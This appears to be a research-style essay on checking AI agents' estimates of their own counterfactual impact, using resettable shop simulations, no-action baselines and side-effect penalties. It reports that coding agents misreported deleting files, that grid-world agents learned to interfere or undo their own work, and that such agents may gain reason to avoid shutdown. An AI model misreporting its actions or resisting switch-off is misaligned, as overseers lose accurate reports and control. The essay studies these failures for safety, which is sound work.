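# Scoring AI agents' estimates of their own counterfactual impact in resettable environments

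## The estimate and the argument that resetting can check it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on other software, for example by editing files, running commands, changing database records or sending messages. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between the outcome when it acts and the outcome when it does not, from the same starting state. Agents can estimate this difference, and their supervisors often act on the estimates. An estimate is hard to check because normally only one of the two outcomes happens. In a resettable computer environment, a tester can produce both by saving the state, letting the agent act, restoring the saved state and letting the same amount of time pass without the agent. The tester can then compare the estimate with the difference between the two outcomes.

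### Potential outcomes

Y is whatever someone decides to measure at a set later time, and it can have many components, such as the status of every order in a shop. Y1 is its value if the agent acts, Y0 is its value if the agent does not, and the impact is Y1 − Y0. Statisticians call Y1 and Y0 potential outcomes, and Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, traces their formal use to Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923. Rubin defines them for a unit, which is a physical object at a particular place and time, and a treatment that someone could give to that unit or withhold from it. Here the unit is the environment at the moment the agent could start, and the treatment is the agent's run.

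The starting state appears in neither term, so impact differs from a before-and-after comparison, which credits the agent with everything that happened while it worked. The definition is also incomplete until the comparison is specified. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, pointed out that the effect of one cause is always relative to another. For an agent, that other cause is a no-action baseline, which is the course of events, specified in advance, that represents the agent doing nothing.

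We can observe Y1 if the agent acts or Y0 if it holds back, but not both. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, if a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, nobody can see the score the same child would have got that year from the standard one. Holland described two ways of dealing with the problem. The statistical way is to treat some units and not others, then estimate the average effect, which is the mean of Y1 minus the mean of Y0. If effects vary a good deal between units, this average can be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, such as the cancellation a shopkeeper is deciding on.

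The other way is to assume that two moments or two objects are equivalent. Most people who flick a light switch will say they know what the room would have looked like if they hadn't. They are assuming that the room responds the same way from one minute to the next, and that earlier flicks have no lasting effect on it. A laboratory scientist makes a similar assumption about two specimens prepared to look identical. Holland called such assumptions untestable, though careful work can make them plausible.

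Restoring a saved state is an attempt to create that sameness by erasing the traces of the first run, so that the second run starts from the same unit. Strictly speaking, the Fundamental Problem remains, since nobody can observe the same moment twice. But the state of a computer is data, so a tester can compare a restored copy with the original, which is impossible with a person. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for testing claims about which step made an agent fail, includes such a check. The software re-executes the agent's recorded actions, confirms that every observation matches the original byte for byte, and only then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue.

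### Nine new cancellations, two of them the agent's

An agent working in a shop's order system is asked to cancel order 17. The shop also has a nightly job, a scheduled program that cancels unpaid orders whether or not an agent is present. A tester saves the system's state, lets the agent work and the night pass, and finds nine newly cancelled orders. The tester then restores the saved state and lets the same night pass without the agent. This time there are seven newly cancelled orders, all among the earlier nine. The other two are order 17 and a linked order that the system cancelled along with it.

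| Comparison | Difference in cancelled orders |
|---|---|
| Agent's run against the starting state | 9 |
| No-action run against the starting state | 7 |
| Agent's run against the no-action run | 2 |

So Y1 is 9, Y0 is 7, and the agent's impact is two cancellations. Comparing the system before and after gives nine, which wrongly includes the nightly job's cancellations. Counting only the cancellation the agent was told to make gives one, which omits the linked order. Cancelling the linked order is a side effect, a change the agent caused that its task did not call for, and it is probably what the shopkeeper would most want to know about.

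*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a real test environment that closely resembles the example. It simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, in which an agent talks to simulated customers and cancels or modifies their pending orders by calling functions that write to a database. Only those functions can change the database, so Y0 is the starting state and a before-and-after comparison gives the right answer. In the example, the nightly job makes Y0 differ from the starting state, and live systems have many such jobs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the same action on the web can have different consequences depending on delayed updates and on changes made by other services.

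### Snapshots and reruns

A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's state from which runs can start again. Restoring a snapshot puts the environment back into that state, and a rerun is a fresh run from there. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that offers these operations to agents and their users, along with a "fork" that starts several isolated branches from one saved state. The conditions being compared are called arms, as in a medical trial. Here they are an action arm and a no-action arm.

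A reset must restore more than the agent's files and conversation. *DeltaBox* (2026) divides the state of a sandbox, the isolated space where an agent runs its commands, into files and the memory of running programs. If only the files are restored, the programs' memory no longer matches them. Guo and colleagues add the state held by outside services, noting that rewinding an agent's conversation does not undo a database update. In the shop, a tester who restored only the conversation would begin the no-action run with order 17 already cancelled and would wrongly conclude that the agent had no effect.

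*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) allows for chance in defining how closely a rerun must match the original. A sandbox qualifies for a given number of steps if any fixed sequence of that many actions has the same distribution of results from the restored snapshot as from the original state. Individual runs may still differ, so a tester repeats both arms and compares their means. This again gives an average effect, but for one starting state instead of a population of them. The physics simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) meets a stricter standard. When its random seed (the number from which a program generates its random draws) is fixed, the same actions produce a bit-identical history, so two branches can share everything up to the one change under study. A single pair of runs is then enough to show the effect of that change under that seed.

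*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) illustrates what such interventions add to observation. It describes an experiment with two trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end. In the ordinary mazes, the type of floor always corresponded to the position of the reward, and both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. Observing them in these mazes, however many times, could not have distinguished the two agents. The experimenters then moved the reward independently of the floor. When the reward was on the left, one agent still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536 because it had been following the floor. The experiment examined what drives an agent's behaviour, not what that behaviour does to the world, and neither agent gave any estimate, but the same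 logic applies here.

### Forecasts and reports

An agent can estimate its impact before it acts (a forecast) or afterwards (a report). The same pair of runs can check both, but forecasts and reports require different knowledge. When the agent makes a forecast, Y1 and Y0 both lie in the future. In the shop, it has to foresee that cancelling order 17 will also cancel the linked order. By the time of the report, Y1 has happened and the agent can look it up, provided it looks in the right place, but it still cannot observe Y0. If it sees nine new cancellations, it has to work out that seven would have happened anyway.

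An agent could easily be good at one and poor at the other. For example, an agent that knows how the order system links orders but doesn't know about the nightly job can correctly forecast its own two cancellations and then report nine.

People can use a forecast to help decide whether to let the agent go ahead, and a report to help decide whether to accept, repair or undo the result.

### Why anyone wants the estimate checked

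The usual safeguard on agents that can do damage is to make them pause for a person's approval before a consequential step. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the τ-bench rules for a shop agent, which must list the details of an action and obtain an explicit yes before it cancels an order. If the list leaves out the linked order, the customer has agreed to something other than what the agent will do.

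*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much approvers depend on what they read. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions on an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. With a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. With a screen that also gave the exact action, the original restriction, the relevant history and a statement of the combined consequence, they approved 24.2%. Most of that drop came from the added information, since a plain log with the same facts in time order brought the figure down to 32.5%. The further gain from spelling out the consequence is statistically uncertain. The facts on these screens represented the output of a trusted monitor, which never relies on the agent's own account. An agent's forecast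 could help approvers in the same way only if it were accurate.

Outside the laboratory, people who approve agents' actions get less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files and found that approval prompts show commands but not their effects. A request to build a project looks routine even when a malicious component in it will read the user's private keys. The agents also did not reliably know afterwards what they had done. One wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among cases where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and made false statements about what had happened in 11%. Somebody thought these cases bad enough to publish, so the percentages are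 weak evidence of how often agents misreport in ordinary work, but the cases do show that an agent's account can be badly wrong when somebody needs it.

Careful people do not necessarily fill the gap. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The effects of an action, such as a deleted file, may never appear in the code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends that tools make the consequences and reversibility of actions clearer. An agent's own estimate is an obvious source of this information and the easiest to get.

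Ordinary benchmarks give little indication of whether that source is any good. Most public leaderboards for agents still rank them by a single outcome score, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The five benchmarks that Dong and colleagues audited check outcomes such as the final state of a virtual machine, particular fields in business records, or whether an answer matches a reference answer. These checks don't measure an agent's impact, let alone how well the agent knows its impact. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because many of them require refusing the customer and leaving the database unchanged. The same agent passes 6% of the shop tasks.

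Some benchmarks penalise side effects. In the business workflows of *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), an agent passes only if the final database contains exactly the required changes, so an agent that cancelled a linked order without authority would fail. But the grader finds the extra cancellation, and the agent's score would be the same whether or not the agent had foreseen it.

### The argument in five premises

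The case for checking estimates by resetting rests on five premises.

1. Doing nothing is well defined. Before the test, somebody can specify a single course of events that stands for the agent not acting. In the shop this is an ordinary night, with the nightly job and without the agent.
2. The record covers the changes that matter. If the agent alters something people care about, the alteration shows up in what the tester compares, which in the shop means the status of every order and not of order 17 alone.
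3. The two runs differ only in whether the agent acted. The nightly job meets the same orders at the same hour in both.
4. The best score goes to the truthful estimate. An agent whose own best estimate is two cancellations cannot expect to gain by stating one, or nine.
5. Accuracy in the test carries over to use. An agent that estimates well in copies of the shop also estimates well in the shop itself, where nobody restores anything.

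If doing nothing is well defined, the record is complete and the runs are properly matched, then subtracting one run's recorded outcome from the other's gives the agent's impact. This measurement doesn't depend on the agent's estimate, so it can be used to check it. If the scoring rule rewards truthful estimates, a tester can treat the score as evidence of what the agent can work out. Otherwise, the score might only reflect which answers are rewarded. The score is useful to a person about to approve a real cancellation only if the agent's performance in tests carries over to real use.

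The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If accuracy does not carry over outside the test, the scores still rank agents within it. If the scoring favours low numbers, the two runs still show that the agent caused two cancellations, but the tester can no longer tell from an answer of "one" whether the agent overlooked the linked order or left it out on purpose. A mismatch between the runs does more harm. If the nightly job started late in the no-action run and caught only five orders before the tester counted them, the measured impact would be four, and an agent that correctly answered "two" would lose marks.

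## What counts as the agent doing nothing

In the shop, the agent doing nothing meant an ordinary night, with the nightly job running and the agent absent. Few people would dispute that definition for one small task in a quiet shop. Researchers who wanted to penalise AI systems for side effects needed a more exact one, and they went through several because each gave their agents a reason to do something perverse. Many of those failures matter only for penalties, but some also affect the checking of estimates, and language-model agents add further difficulties.

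### Baselines for a penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward for finishing a task gives the agent no reason to leave everything else alone, so *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty for impact. At each step the agent receives r − β·d, where r is the task reward, d is the distance between the current state and a baseline state, and β sets the weight of that distance.

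Write s(t) for the state after t steps, and s(t; k) for the state at time t if the agent acts for the first k steps and then does nothing. A step of doing nothing has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The main candidates are then:

| Baseline | What the penalty compares at time t |
|---|---|
| Starting state | s(t) with s(0) |
| Inaction from the start | s(t) with s(t; 0) |
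| Stepwise inaction | s(t) with s(t; t−1) |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | s(t+j; t) with s(t+j; t−1), for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid games. In one game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. A penalty that compares the present with the starting state counts the eaten sushi against the agent, although the agent did nothing to cause this. The agent can avoid this penalty by knocking the dish off the belt so that the person can't eat the sushi. This interference appeared with two of the three distance measures, relative reachability (the loss of reachable states) and attainable utility (the change in the agent's ability to earn other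 rewards). The third measure gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did, so interfering did not reduce it.

Comparing against inaction from the start removes the incentive to interfere, because the person eats the sushi in the comparison as well. But it can create an incentive for the agent to undo what it has achieved, which is called offsetting. In another game, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the comparison, so an agent that saves it is penalized at every later step that the vase stays intact. Several versions of the penalty taught the agent to take the vase off, collect the points and put it back on the belt. Versions that counted only irreversible losses avoided this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so brought no penalty.

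Stepwise inaction restarts the comparison at each step, from the state just before the agent's last action. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase off the belt and earns the reward. After that, the vase is off the belt in both of the states being compared, so putting it back would not reduce the penalty. Every stepwise version in the experiment left the vase safe.

A one-step comparison misses effects that take longer to appear. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also has a vase on the belt. Inaction rollouts catch the delayed effect by simulating what happens from both states if the agent does nothing further. The vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state s(t) but not in the rollout from the baseline state s(t; t−1), so the agent is penalized for the breakage at the step when it puts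 the vase on the belt.

Even with rollouts, the penalty can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of a car that keeps its speed unless somebody brakes. The agent accelerates along a straight road toward a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. It is penalized for the predicted death when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. At the light, doing nothing means driving through, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty and braking probably does. Using inaction from the start as the baseline would give the agent a reason to stop.

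Some offsetting is desirable, such as braking at the light. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) surveys the design choices for impact regularizers and tries to separate good offsetting from bad. In one example, an agent sent shopping has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase indoors. Closing the door is good offsetting because it undoes a by-product of the errand, whereas putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt is bad because it undoes the task's intended result.

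Vika's remedy is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and to reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it loses reward if it undoes the task. Lindner and colleagues doubted that this would work in general, because the reward might be large enough to outweigh harm the agent does after finishing, many tasks have no finishing point, and an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded that no existing baseline allowed desirable offsetting while preventing the harmful kind.

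### A driver who does nothing

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless, or at least unremarkable. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a winding road, which will crash if its driver does nothing. Under stepwise inaction, an agent driving the car could spill coffee all over it without penalty, because the crash caused by doing nothing would have spilled the coffee anyway. Starting the comparison earlier does not always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent takes over from a person on a motorway, the car is already moving in the starting state.

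Following the road would be a more sensible baseline, but that rule is specific to driving, and the researchers wanted a baseline that suited any task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each environment, though they admit that this takes time and is not always feasible. Commenting on Vika's post, TurnTrout proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. Vika held that a baseline represents what happens by default, whether or not it ought to happen, and is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause.

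### Effects that pass through people

Plain stepwise inaction also misses most effects that depend on how people react. If an agent's message annoys a customer who cancels an order an hour later, both of the states being compared include the annoyed customer from the next step on, so the agent is never penalized for the cancellation. Rollouts capture the effect only if they predict the customer's reaction.

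Researchers disagree about whether to penalize the agent at all for changes other people make. If the agent is penalized for every change, whoever makes it, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Researchers call this clinginess, and the agent that removes the sushi is a mild case. With an inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalized for what people would have done anyway, but it is still penalized for how they respond to it, so it may try to keep them from responding. If the penalty leaves those responses out, the agent can cause damage without being penalized by getting a person to do it.

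One proposed compromise is to have the person in the no-action branch behave as if they had seen the agent act. The person's change of mind then occurs in both branches, so it doesn't count toward the agent's impact. This causes a problem when the agent's action makes the person's action possible. Suppose the agent pushes a vase within someone's reach, and that person decides to smash it. In the no-action branch, the person makes the same decision but cannot reach the vase, so the agent is blamed for the person's choice. A more elaborate rule can avoid this, but under that rule an agent that moved the vase because it expected the person to smash it also escapes blame.

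### The same baselines as questions

When an evaluator checks estimates, the baseline defines the question, and the agent's score depends on how close its answer comes. Having a small impact does not raise the agent's score, so the agent has no reason to take away sushi or put vases back, provided that it cannot improve its score by changing the outcome to match its estimate. The complaint about perverse incentives therefore no longer applies, and the remaining question is whether the baseline gives a difference that somebody wants to know.

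The starting state is still a bad baseline. It would attribute the sushi a person ate to the agent, just as it attributed the nightly job's seven cancellations to the shop's agent. Inaction from the start works much better as a baseline for a question about impact than for a penalty. It correctly gives an impact of one vase saved if the agent lifts the vase off the belt, and none if the agent then puts the vase back and it breaks.

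If the baseline is an empty driver's seat, the car crashes, so any competent driver gets credit for preventing a crash on every journey. A driver who spills coffee on the upholstery counts as having done no extra damage, because the crash would have damaged it at least as much. This comparison is correct, but few passengers would need it. A passenger choosing between the agent and a taxi needs the taxi driver as the baseline. Neither baseline is more accurate, so the evaluator has to choose the one that fits the decision at hand.

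The objection about delayed effects still fully applies. A tester who measures too early will miss what happens to a vase that is still travelling along the belt. As with a rollout, the solution is to look further ahead, but this is easier with two copies of a real system because the tester only has to let both run until a stated time, not predict what they would do. That time has to be late enough for the relevant effects to appear. In the shop, a count taken before the nightly job has finished could differ from one taken in the morning.

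The tester also still has to decide whether to count people's reactions as part of the agent's impact. Suppose the shop's agent emails the customer to confirm the cancellation, and the customer, annoyed about the linked order, cancels two more. If a simulated customer responds to what it receives in each run, the agent's run ends with eleven new cancellations and the no-action run with seven, so the impact is four. If the tester scripts the customer to cancel those two orders in both runs, the no-action run ends with nine and the impact is two. Four is the better figure for a shopkeeper deciding whether to let the agent go ahead, because the shop will lose all four orders. Two would suit an engineer who wants to know what the order system does with the agent's command. Counting the customer's reaction in a penalty might teach the agent to manage the customer, but counting it in an estimate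 only requires the agent to predict what the customer will do.

### "Nothing" for a language-model agent

The grid games included an explicit action for doing nothing, but a language model has no such action. On each turn it produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into commands. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) mentions that inaction for AI systems in general could be defined as never switching the system on or as having it output something like an empty string.

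Starting an agent that then waits can have a different result from never starting it. In the shop, an agent that logs in, opens order 17 and then waits might lock the record, so that the nightly job has to skip it, which wouldn't happen if nobody had started the agent. Lindner and colleagues point out that the mere presence of an agent can influence its environment. An empty output is also ambiguous, because some agent software treats a turn without a command as the end of the run, while other software prompts the model again.

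A tester could instead end the run immediately. The do-nothing agent in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which passed many of τ-bench's airline tasks, works this way. It passes when the right response is to refuse a refund, even though the customer never receives an answer. This baseline is adequate if the outcome includes only the database, but not if it also includes what the customer knows or does next, because refusing the customer is then different from not answering.

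Many people think of an agent declining to act as refusal. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents know when not to act. The agent should go ahead in one version of each pair and hold back in the other. To hold back, it must explicitly refuse or ask for clarification, and an agent that silently stops halfway fails. The graders check the agent's commands as well as its final message, because the two can disagree. For example, some agents cancelled a flight before finding that the rebooking the user wanted was impossible. They then declined to continue, which looked like abstention in the final message even though the user had already lost the flight.

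A refusal is an action with its own effects, even when it serves as the baseline. A shopkeeper who reads "I can't cancel this order" may cancel it by hand, while one who hears nothing may assume the job is done. An evaluator who uses a refusal as the baseline should write the message in advance and send the same one every time.

Doing nothing can also mean leaving the task to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for a setting in which an agent can hand any step over to a human. The reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over. Against this baseline, an agent's impact is how much better or worse it does than the person it replaces. An employer choosing between the two would want to know this, but in a test somebody has to play the person, and different people do the job differently. A fixed script,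 such as an existing program that handles cancellations without a language model, avoids this problem because the tester can run it identically every time.

Research on how agents behave gives "nothing" other meanings, which a reader could easily mistake for inaction. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) defines a tool's usefulness as the model's performance with the tool minus its performance without it. The model still answers the question when the tool is missing. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the effect of one event in an agent's run as U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅]), the value of the run minus its value with the event set to "nothing". The symbol ∅ covers deleting, replacing and neutralising the event, which may give different answers.

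*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the term "null intervention" for resampling the agent's action from the same model in the same situation. An agent that always cancels the order will cancel it again under a null intervention, so the measured effect will be zero. This suits Shah's purpose of finding the step at which a failed run could still have gone differently, but it does not measure the difference the agent made to the shop.

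In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) also resamples actions and rejects removing them, arguing that deleting a step puts the system into situations outside its normal range. This objection is fair if the agent has to continue from a history with a missing step. It is much weaker if the no-action arm contains no agent at all, because a shop without an agent is within the normal range.

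### One action or the whole run

So far the agent has either done its job or been absent for the whole night. An approver often faces a narrower decision, such as whether to allow the command that cancels order 17. The no-action arm then needs a rule for what happens after the blocked command. The agent might resume on its next turn or do nothing after that.

These rules give different answers in the shop. If the tester replaces the command with an empty turn and lets the agent resume, the agent sees that order 17 is still open and cancels it a minute later. That also cancels the linked order, and by morning there are nine new cancellations, the same as before. If the agent instead does nothing from then on, there are only seven. The table also includes a clerk who takes over, knows about the link and separates the two orders before cancelling order 17.

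| What follows the blocked command | New cancellations by morning | Impact of the agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resumes on its next turn | 9 | 0 |
| Nothing from here on | 7 | 2 |
| A clerk handles the request | 8 | 1 |

All three impacts are correct. The impact is zero when the agent is free to try again, because blocking one command will not save the linked order. Letting the command through has an impact of two when nobody else would act. The impact is one when the clerk would do the work instead, because the shop loses one more order by using the agent than by using the clerk.

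Several recent studies of agents use the version in which the agent resumes. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied the saved state at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a test environment for agents that use software tools. In each copy they forced one turn, which could be a question to the user, a search, a reversible change or an irreversible one, and then let the unmodified agent finish. Doing nothing was not an option, so the results compare actions with one another. Liu and colleagues also note that each result covers a single forced turn and does not capture the cumulative effect of a controller that overrides the agent repeatedly. *ReplayRCA* also lets the agent resume, and compares the result with continuations from the agent's original action.

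Medical statisticians faced the same choice in trials of phone apps that decide many times a day whether to treat someone, such as with a prompt. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) compares treatment now with no treatment now, and in both cases withholds treatment for the rest of a fixed period. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) describes this definition alongside an earlier one, in which the trial's usual policy resumes right after that decision. It also allows treatment to be withheld for K further decisions before the usual policy resumes, which covers the cases in between. The right choice depends on the scientific question. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) applies these methods to interventions on AI agents and fits a separate model for each continuation,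 including one with no further treatment.

In the version with nothing afterwards, the effects of the individual actions add up to the impact of the whole run. Let Y(k) be the outcome at a fixed final time if the agent takes its first k actions and then stops. The effect of action k is Y(k) − Y(k−1), which is the comparison used in stepwise inaction with rollouts. If the agent takes n actions, the sum of their effects is Y(n) − Y(0), because the intermediate terms cancel. If outcomes are random, the same holds for their averages. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (2015) describes a statistical method based on the same idea, which removes the effect of each "blip" of treatment in turn.

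Suppose the agent in the shop notices that the linked order was also cancelled and reinstates it. Then Y(0) is 7, Y(1) is 9 and Y(2) is 8. The cancelling command has an effect of +2, the repair has an effect of −1, and the run as a whole adds one cancellation. A penalty that counted only the size of each change would total three. This is why the stepwise penalty penalized braking at the red light, although the signed effect of braking cancels the harm accelerating would have caused. If the agent resumes after each blocked action, the effects of the actions no longer sum to the effect of the run. The agent would cancel the order or reinstate the linked one on the next turn, so each action has an effect of zero even though the run has an effect of one.

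Stopping the agent after each action has a drawback too. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but can't prepare its landing because the rollout allows it no further actions, so the jump looks worse than it would be in practice. They suggest rolling out the agent's own policy instead. In the shop, an approver who sees "+2" for the cancelling command doesn't learn that the agent intends to repair the damage. The impact of the whole run, +1, includes the repair.

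Mahale also examines continuing the run by replaying the agent's later actions exactly as they were. In an invented example, a retrieval step supplies half of the final result directly, and a later command that usually copies what the retrieval found supplies the other half. Mahale starts from a run in which both halves succeeded, giving a result of 1, and resamples the retrieval, which then fails half the time. If the later command responds to the new retrieval, the average result falls by 0.50. If the tester replays the later command unchanged, it falls by only 0.25. The replayed command is also implausible, because the agent would have issued it only one time in ten after the retrieval changed. In the shop, replaying the later steps after a blocked cancellation could send the customer an email confirming a cancellation that never happened.

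For most approval decisions, it is better to estimate the impact of the whole run, from approval until the agent finishes. Naiff and Goel consider a similar comparison for penalties, in which the agent commits to a policy for a fixed period and the baseline is inaction over the same period. They accept that this permits some offsetting within the period and argue that a little may be desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. The comparison can still miss effects that appear after the period ends. Single actions are still worth measuring when a person approves them one at a time, as long as the evaluator specifies what happens after a refusal.

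### A question with one answer

Epidemiologists have argued over how precisely a counterfactual must be defined. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman on studies of body weight, who hold that if the counterfactual is vague, "any causal contrast involving that counterfactual outcome will be ill defined". Exercise and liposuction may bring a person to the same weight but have different effects on mortality. The paper argues against making this a general rule, because it would forbid epidemiologists from treating obesity as a cause at all. An evaluator with a resettable environment has no such reason to leave the counterfactual vague, since someone has to write the no-action arm as a procedure for a computer to run.

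For the shop, a question with only one answer could read as follows. At six in the evening, the agent receives a request to cancel order 17. In one copy of the shop, the agent works until it finishes. In the other, nobody starts the agent or handles the request, and no reply goes out. In both copies, the nightly job runs as usual and simulated customers respond to any messages they receive. How many more orders are marked as cancelled at eight the next morning in the copy with the agent than in the copy without it?

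Each of these details can change the answer. Both copies include everything the agent did before the snapshot, so if the tester took the snapshot after the cancellation, the agent's remaining impact would be zero. The sentence about who else handles the request excludes the clerk, and the sentence about customers determines whether their reactions count. Because the agent works until it finishes, the estimate covers the whole run. A question about a single command would also have to specify whether the agent may try again.

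The evaluator has to fix all of this before the runs. Otherwise, they could choose whichever of the three impacts in the table best matched the agent's estimate. The agent also needs the same description of the baseline. Without it, an agent might answer "zero" because it assumes the shopkeeper would otherwise have cancelled the order by hand, and the evaluator would mark it wrong even if it understood the shop well.

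## Which changes are counted

The question about the shop was how many more orders are marked as cancelled by morning. The answer would still be two if the agent had also emailed a customer twice or deleted a product description. The second premise is that the record covers the changes that matter. Whether this is true depends partly on what the tester asks the agent for, which could be a list of everything it changes, the options it removes, or its effect on a named outcome.

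### A list of differences

A state difference is a list of the recorded items that differ between two states of an environment. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark built on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, computes one from database tables. The list contains the records that exist only in the later state, only in the earlier state, or in both but with different contents. *Agent-Diff* compares the end of an agent's run with its start, but measuring impact requires comparing the end of the agent's run with the end of the no-action run.

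An agent can describe a state difference in words, such as "order 17 and the order linked to it change from open to cancelled", and the tester can check the agent's list of changes line by line against the actual list. Both lists need the same unit of change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a log that keeps every write from a state difference that keeps only the net result. If the agent cancels the linked order and then reinstates it, the log has two entries for that order and the state difference has none.

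A plain list also gives trivial and serious changes the same weight. In a database, a new "last updated" time takes up one line, and so does a deleted customer. Naiff and Goel describe the extreme case, in which every action rearranges atoms and so changes the world enormously. One proposed remedy is to track billions of chosen features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, but somebody still has to decide which features matter. If changes were measured by mass displaced, a slight shift in the planets' orbits over a billion years would outweigh the death of everyone on Earth. Agent-Diff leaves part of this decision to task writers, who can name fields to ignore, such as update times.

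The more serious problem is that the record can omit effects that matter to impact. The replicas in Agent-Diff answer an agent's requests as the real services would, but they need not reproduce internal effects such as notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant to scoring an agent. Leaving these effects out is reasonable when checking whether the agent finished its task, but it would be a mistake when estimating impact, because a coworker who receives a notification may act on it.

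### Options lost

Cancelling an order for good and cancelling one that staff can reinstate may look identical in a state difference. Relative reachability, one of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested in their grid games, separates the two. It starts from R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x, which is the expected value of γ^N when an agent takes the best route. N is the number of steps the route takes and γ is a discount of at most 1. Reachability is therefore 1 for the current state and 0 for a state the agent can never reach. If s is the actual state, s′ the baseline state and S the set of all states, then

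d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y in S.

The formula averages the losses in reachability and ignores the gains. Suppose the whole environment is one order, which can be open, shipped or cancelled. Staff can ship or cancel an open order in one step, and γ is 0.9. The table gives the reachability of each status.

| Status to reach | From open | From cancelled, if final | From cancelled, if staff can reinstate |
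|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shipped | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Cancelled | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

In the baseline, the order stays open. A final cancellation reduces the reachability of "open" by 1 and of "shipped" by 0.9, so its relative reachability penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. If staff can reinstate the order, the reductions are 0.1 and 0.09, and the penalty is about 0.06.

Attainable utility replaces the states with a set 𝓡 of reward functions, called auxiliary rewards because they are not the agent's task. V_r(s) is the most reward of type r that the agent could collect from state s:

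d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|, summed over every r in 𝓡.

If each of the three statuses has its own auxiliary reward, worth one point the first time the order has that status, the values are the same as in the table. But this measure also counts the 0.1 gain from being closer to "cancelled", so it gives 0.67 for the final cancellation and 0.10 for the reversible one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built this measure into a penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, an agent that takes action a in state s receives

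R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of type i obtainable after the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues counted gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch gains options. They generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and in their small grid worlds five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

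These measures miss harm that leaves the recorded options intact. For example, an agent that sends a customer's address to a stranger does harm without changing what anyone can do with an order. The measures also describe the agent's options, which may differ from the shopkeeper's. If the shopkeeper can reinstate a cancelled order but the agent can't, the measure records the cancellation as permanent, although the shop has lost very little.

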